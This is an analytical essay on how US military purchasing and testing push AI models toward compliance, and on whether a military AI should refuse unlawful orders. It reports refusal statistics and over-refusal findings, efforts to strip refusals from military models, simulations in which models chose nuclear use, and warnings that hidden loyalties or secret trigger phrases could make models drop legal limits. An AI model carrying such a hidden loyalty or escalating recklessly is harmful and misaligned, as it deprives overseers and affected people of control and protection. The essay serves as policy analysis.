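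NSPM-11 makes exclusion a general policy. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers subcontractors, although agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. The memorandum doesn't specify how many incidents make a pattern. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the policies to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

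A supplier whose model nobody else can match is better able to resist. In April 2026, weeks after the designations, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, Anthropic's new model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. But Anthropic was offering Mythos for defending computer networks, a use that neither of its two limits restricts, so this doesn't show that the Pentagon would accept those limits in exchange for a better model.

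### Retraining for military use

Before the dispute, Anthropic had dealt with unwanted refusals by offering the government Claude Gov, a version for national security users that it had supplied since March 2025. The commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect a harmful request and sometimes block it. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives requests a risk score, but it can't block them, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

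Military demand can change the military version of a model without changing the public version. Hegseth's deadline makes this harder, because suppliers would have only 30 days after each public release to adapt the model. I expect suppliers to respond by building models whose refusals they can easily adjust for each customer, although the published documents don't require this.

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, measured how often public models refuse military questions. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes models for the military and so has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary ones are unsuitable. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the special forces, wrote 221 questions without help from AI. The questions had to be realistic and common, but the veterans also picked ones that models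 were likely to refuse.

The researchers asked 31 public models the questions. Software flagged replies containing phrases such as "I can't", and a second AI model classified each flagged reply as a refusal, an evasion or a statement that the model lacked the information. DeepSeek R1 answered the most questions (66.7 per cent) and GPT-5 Nano the fewest (1.5 per cent).

| Public model | Answered (%) | Refused (%) | Evaded the question (%) |
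|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1 | 41.6 | 0.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 54.6 | 3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6 | 83.3 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 97.3 | 0.8 |

These rates don't measure how often a model would refuse a soldier's everyday requests. If 2 per cent of those requests resembled the veterans' questions and the model refused half of them, it would refuse about one request in every 100. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released newer ones. The results also don't describe government versions such as Claude Gov. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned a blank reply to another 12.8 per cent of the questions, probably because of separate safeguards around the model. The researchers think its maker could easily remove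 these safeguards for military customers.

The two Grok results suggest a problem with predictability. The version that reasons before answering refused twice as often as the one that doesn't. If a model always refuses a certain kind of task, an officer can give that task to someone else, but it is much harder to plan around a refusal rate that doubles when somebody changes a setting.

A public model that EdgeRunner had already trained on military material still refused 96.7 per cent of the questions, compared with 97 per cent before that training. The company then removed most refusals from its own model, with a small average loss of performance on other military tasks. FitzGerald and colleagues recommend aiming for zero refusals in military models. Their questions were meant to be legitimate, so a perfect score wouldn't show how a model would respond to an unlawful order or settle whether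 it should refuse one.

### Acceptance tests

The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude test each new version before anyone uses it in operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with baselines and with people's responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. A model would presumably do badly if it refused a lawful task or behaved very differently from its predecessor, so the tests should favour compliance and predictability.

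Tests are much worse at finding rare behaviour. If a model does something unwanted in one out of every 10,000 prompts, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Judge Lin noted that the government hadn't explained why its testing couldn't find hidden biases in Claude, and this arithmetic offers a partial explanation. But it applies to every company's models, so it is a reason to test for longer rather than to single out one supplier. Longer testing is difficult with a 30-day deadline, and Hegseth's strategy lists testing among the possible "blockers" to rapid use of AI and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law.

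NSPM-11 required the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to propose standard test methods by 3 October 2026. Those methods may be classified. Their criteria for failure could matter more than any definition in the memorandum.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a published test, shows how much depends on the scoring. It has 519 multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the American military's ethics regulation. AI models drafted the questions from the official texts, and people checked them. One question describes an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians and asks what the main constraint is. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the attackers take feasible precautions and the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage.

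Average scores ranged from 81.1 per cent for Mistral 7B to 95.4 per cent for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. Most of the 21 models were old when the paper appeared, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The models did worst on moral reasoning and the treatment of prisoners. They seldom refused, perhaps because the researchers had removed violent wording from the questions. Single terms, such as "engage" or "hostile intent", seemed to trigger some refusals in questions about when troops may fire.

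Johns and colleagues count any reply other than one of the listed options as a refusal, and any refusal as a failure. This makes sense for questions with a clear answer in an official text. But a model that said the answer depended on what was near the target would get the same score as one that refused to discuss war. If the Pentagon's own tests work this way, they will penalise models for admitting doubt as well as for refusing. EdgeRunner's test at least has a separate category for replies that say there is too little information, although these still lower a model's answer rate.

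A multiple-choice test also can't show how a model behaves when carrying out a task. A model may correctly answer questions about the rule on excessive civilian harm and still help plan an attack that breaks it. Testing for that would require a realistic task that includes an unlawful step.

### Feedback from users

Once a model is in service, its users affect whether the Pentagon keeps paying for it. Hegseth's strategy calls for gathering their feedback "within days not years" and measuring how much they use each AI system and how much it helps their missions. Future funding is to depend mainly on these measurements. The strategy also requires systems with replaceable parts, so that the Pentagon can swap one model for another without the original contractor's help. This makes it easy to drop a model that users dislike.

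Measures of use favour compliance, since people soon abandon a tool that won't do what they ask. These measures may also work against candour. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 100 wrong. One answers everything with confidence. The other marks 150 of its answers as doubtful, including 80 of the wrong ones. This leaves its users with 20 unmarked errors instead of 100, but it also gives them 150 answers to check. Busy users may prefer the confident model because it doesn't give them this extra work.

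Measuring the effect on missions could correct this, but only if somebody finds the errors. People will notice a wrong spare-parts order within a week, but they may never discover a wrong guess about who lives in a building, especially if a strike destroys the evidence. Feedback is therefore likely to reward candour more in logistics than in targeting, where candour matters most. This is an inference from the strategy's incentives, since the Pentagon has published no results from these measures.

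### The expected pressure on each disposition

In the table below, "documented" means that an official text or ruling states the demand. It doesn't mean that anyone has measured a change in the models.

| Disposition | Expected pressure | Documented or inferred? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Strongly upward for lawful tasks | Documented | The "any lawful use" clause and the ban on limiting usage policies |
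| Refusal | Strongly downward for lawful tasks; unclear for unlawful ones | Documented for suppliers' limits; partly inferred for the model's own refusals | The 2026 strategy, the D.C. Circuit ruling and EdgeRunner's aim of no refusals |
| Predictability | Upward from testing, downward from rapid replacement | Inferred | NSPM-11 asks for reliability and robustness instead; new models are due within 30 days |
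| Initiative | Upward within a task, downward beyond it | Documented within a task; inferred beyond it | The strategy's agent projects; NSPM-11's demand for steerable systems |
| Candour about doubt | Probably downward, unless tests reward it | Inferred | Funding that follows use, and tests that may count doubt as failure; the demand for truthful answers pulls the other way |
| Acceptance of being stopped | Upward when the government does the stopping | Documented for the whole system; inferred for the model itself | NSPM-11's definition of controllability and its limits on suppliers |

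## Should a military AI be able to refuse an order?

Military purchasing is pushing AI models to refuse less, but the law requires soldiers to refuse some orders. An army that uses a model for part of a soldier's work has to decide whether the model must refuse those orders too.

### What the law asks of a soldier

A soldier must obey lawful orders and can go to prison for refusing one. But a soldier must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, which any ordinary person would recognise as criminal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. A soldier who obeys one can't escape punishment by blaming the superior who gave it. The legality of many other orders is doubtful. American military law presumes that an order is lawful, so a soldier who refuses a doubtful one risks punishment if it turns out to be lawful.

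Countries differ on when a soldier may disobey an order. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard contrast the United States, where a soldier may disobey only a clearly unlawful order, with Germany, where a soldier may also disobey an order that violates human dignity or serves no military purpose. A company that sold one model to both armies would have to train it to follow a different standard for each.

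Refusals seldom stop an atrocity. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed between 347 and 504 villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. About a hundred soldiers entered the village, and historians know of only a handful who refused to shoot. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers, told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked, and had about a dozen people flown out. His report helped end the killing. Nobody had ordered Thompson to shoot civilians, and he threatened force against his own side, so his actions went beyond refusing an order.

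In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other officers led the army in.

Stanislav Petrov's case is different again, because he helped by reporting doubt about a machine's warning and had no order to refuse. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Petrov, the duty officer, had no power to launch anything. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

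### The case for machines that refuse

Human soldiers may refuse an unlawful order because they think it wrong or because they fear a trial, but a model has no trial to fear. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for AI agents that are loyal to their users and obey the law only to keep those users out of trouble. The paper calls for governments to use agents that refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

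O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, borrow an example from a Supreme Court dissent in which a president orders a Navy commando team to assassinate a political rival. Human commandos would have a legal duty to refuse, and good reason to fear prosecution if they didn't, but AI henchmen might carry out the order. The two lawyers suggest that Congress could limit funding to government AI agents that pass a test of whether they follow the law.

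*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how AI could let someone seize power without the cooperation of soldiers and officials. A leader could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone could hide a loyalty in systems that appear neutral, or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself. Training models to refuse unlawful orders mainly helps in the first case, where the loyalty is open. It does little about a hidden loyalty unless testers can find it, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan warn that a secret phrase might make a model stop following the law.

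Anthropic has adopted a version of this argument for its public models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to shape Claude's behaviour in training, notes that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed "many hands" and asks Claude to think of itself as one of them. Just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the people in power are acting openly, and whether courts, elections and a free press can still check them. The most flagrant cases fall under a "hard constraint", a rule that no user can switch off.

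The hard constraints limit Claude's own actions and don't require it to stop other people. Claude should also not undermine legitimate human efforts to stop or correct it. A model that followed the document would therefore refuse to shoot, but no hard constraint would require it to do what Thompson did.

Anthropic's constitution covers only general-access models. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Anthropic told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". The constitution is therefore no evidence of how a military model behaves. The risk of a coup, however, comes mainly from the models that armies and police forces use.

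### Objections and answers

Armed forces answer to elected leaders, and a machine that refuses their orders could weaken that control. In the United States, the president also interprets the law for the executive branch. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a law-following requirement might intrude on this authority, although they think there are good arguments that it wouldn't. Supporters of the requirement can reply that voters elect the legislature too, and that soldiers already have a duty to refuse unlawful orders. This reply is convincing for plainly criminal orders, but much weaker when the president and Congress disagree about whether a military operation is lawful, because the model would have to act on one branch's interpretation over the other's.

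The company that trains the model also influences what it refuses, which is why the Pentagon accused Anthropic of wanting a veto. An essay in Lawfare argues that treating Claude as a good person obscures the power of the company that builds and configures it. Basing refusals on the law, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, partly answers this objection because the company doesn't write the law. The objection applies more strongly to Anthropic's constitution, because it asks Claude to support checks on power even where no law requires them.

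An enemy might learn to trigger a model's refusals. Johns and colleagues found that one model refused some questions about the law of neutrality, apparently because they mentioned borders and sovereignty. If harmless wording can cause a refusal, an enemy could plant such wording in messages that a model will read. It could also paint red crosses on ammunition trucks so that a model refuses to target them. These attacks on models are hypothetical, and soldiers have always had to deal with false markings. Removing refusals wouldn't protect a model from deception, because a model that obeys every order will also obey forged ones.

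A more serious difficulty is that a model can refuse without judging well. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked 18 model configurations for help getting around rules that didn't deserve compliance, such as unjust or absurd ones. The models refused 75.4 per cent of the requests. In most cases they engaged with what was wrong with the rule, but this had little bearing on whether they helped. The requests were not military, but the results suggest that a model like this might refuse to help a soldier disobey an unlawful order, because disobedience looks like rule-breaking.

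An unlawful order may also be hard to recognise. The officer giving it would probably describe the victims as a threat, and the model might have no other information about them.

Grimal and Pollard are more optimistic about future machines. They propose an AI that would check the target, weigh the expected harm to civilians, and look for motives such as revenge in the person giving the order. It would reject an order that showed human error, even if the order were lawful. They compare this to the system that stops an aircraft from stalling when its pilot makes a mistake. But they note that a malfunctioning system of this kind grounded the Boeing 737 Max, so the comparison also counts against their proposal. Their AI could refuse orders on much broader grounds than any soldier can, and commanders would find it hard to predict when it would refuse.

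Human judgement is fallible too. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), a former platoon leader in the US Army Rangers, describes an order he gave in Afghanistan in 2009. He authorised fire because radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to enemy fighters. His men fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still wants a person to make lethal decisions in close ground combat, but he thinks the outcome might have been different if AI had flagged contradictions in the reports. AI can do that without being able to refuse an order, much as Petrov, who had no power to launch, reported his doubts.

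Refusal could also blur responsibility. If a model checks every order, an officer accused of a war crime could argue that the model had let the order through. An army could deal with this by holding the officer responsible whatever the model did, just as a soldier's obedience doesn't excuse the person who gave the order. But O'Keefe and colleagues point out that loyal machines blur responsibility too. In their example, an AI prison warden tricks the medical staff into withholding a prisoner's medicine. The prisoner could have sued a human warden, but can't sue software and may have nobody else to sue.

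### How models behave in simulated crises

Two studies from 2026 put models in charge of decisions in imagined nuclear crises. Both show how steady the models' judgement is, though neither tested whether a model would refuse an unlawful order.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and Claude in 86 per cent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and only once. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent.

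GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. An army that had tested it only without deadlines would have wrongly judged it cautious, as its opponents in the games did. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Every game also produced a winner, which may have encouraged the models to treat the games as contests.

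*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) instead asked eight models for single recommendations in 151 scenarios. It varied the country that the model was advising and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. Depending on the model, between 8 and 23 per cent of its answers recommended threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended using it in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

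The gap between the two studies comes partly from how they count. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them in about 28 per cent of such games. That is still far below 64 per cent, so playing against an opponent, or having a wider choice of nuclear options, probably also made the models more aggressive.

The models in the second study often contradicted themselves. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and on 24 per cent it recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Gemini was the most consistent but also recommended nuclear use most often, so a consistent model isn't necessarily a restrained one. The models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, although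 this may partly reflect the two countries' real policies. Jensen and colleagues didn't put the questions to people, so it is unclear whether officers would have been more consistent.

A model that gives different advice when someone repeats a question might also refuse erratically. But the models in the second study rarely refused, so their willingness to recommend nuclear threats was a bigger concern than excessive refusal. Both studies used models that their makers have since replaced. A test of refusal would also need a legal standard for right and wrong answers. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses the laws of war as its standard for assessing which targets models choose.

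### An order to fire on a crowd

Suppose a president has illegally postponed an election, and thousands of people are protesting in the capital. A model controls 20 armed robots around the parliament building, and a general orders it to fire on the crowd. The order is manifestly unlawful because the protesters are peaceful. The table shows four ways the model's designers could have prepared it for such an order. It also covers a second case, in which gunmen in the crowd have started shooting at people and an order to fire on the gunmen is lawful.

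| Design | Peaceful crowd, unlawful order | Gunmen in the crowd, lawful order | Can the commander predict what it will do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | It fires | It fires | Yes |
| Refuse orders it judges unlawful | It holds fire if it judges correctly | It may wrongly hold fire | Only as well as its judgement |
| Stop and ask a second person | It fires only if that person agrees | It fires after a delay | Yes, if a fixed rule decides when it stops |
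| Comply and record an objection | It fires | It fires | Yes |

An obedient model gives commanders the predictability that most of them want, but legislators and protesters can't rely on it to follow the law. It would also obey an enemy or a plotter who stole a general's password.

An AI that obeys but records its objection is just as predictable, and the record can serve as evidence at a trial. If the record goes automatically to a court or to parliament, the general may hesitate. But if the general gives the order anyway, the AI still kills the people in the square, and if the coup succeeds there may be no trial. Recording objections is more useful for doubtful orders, where an officer can read the objection before anyone fires, as Ramos would have wanted.

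Refusal protects the crowd if the model judges correctly. If each of 20 soldiers had a 10 per cent chance of refusing an order to fire, two would refuse on average and the others might fire. Twenty copies of one model, however, would probably all refuse or all fire.

Mistaken refusals could easily outnumber correct ones, because unlawful orders are rare. Suppose an army gives 10,000 orders to fire and 10 of them are unlawful. A model that recognises nine of those 10, but also wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the lawful orders, would make nine correct refusals and about 100 mistaken ones, which few commanders would accept. If the model judged only orders to fire on people inside its own country, and there were 100 of these including all 10 unlawful ones, it would still make nine correct refusals but only about one mistake. However, this narrower check would not have covered the orders given at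 My Lai, because the massacre took place in Vietnam and the soldiers were American.

A narrow rule works even better if a second person judges whether the order is lawful. The robots could stop for that judgement on every order to fire on people inside the country, whether or not the order seemed lawful. The model would then only have to identify its location and target. Commanders could plan for the pause because it would happen every time. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules, but they accept rules where mistakes are so severe that predictability becomes critical.

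The second person should be someone outside the general's chain of command, such as a judge on call, because a deputy whom the general appointed would probably agree. The judge would need live video and enough time to look at it. If there really were gunmen in the crowd, people could die during the delay. If the link failed, the robots would have to hold fire. The rule needn't cover a warship's defences against missiles, because there is no time to ask.

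A general who can load different software can turn any of these designs into the obedient one. Removing refusals needn't be hard, as EdgeRunner found with its own military model. A plotter has to win over soldiers one by one, but a single software change could alter all 20 robots. The army could instead put the safeguard in the robots' firing circuits, so that the robots can't shoot without a code from the second person. Such a lock would work whichever model the general installed, and American nuclear weapons already have locks that need a code.
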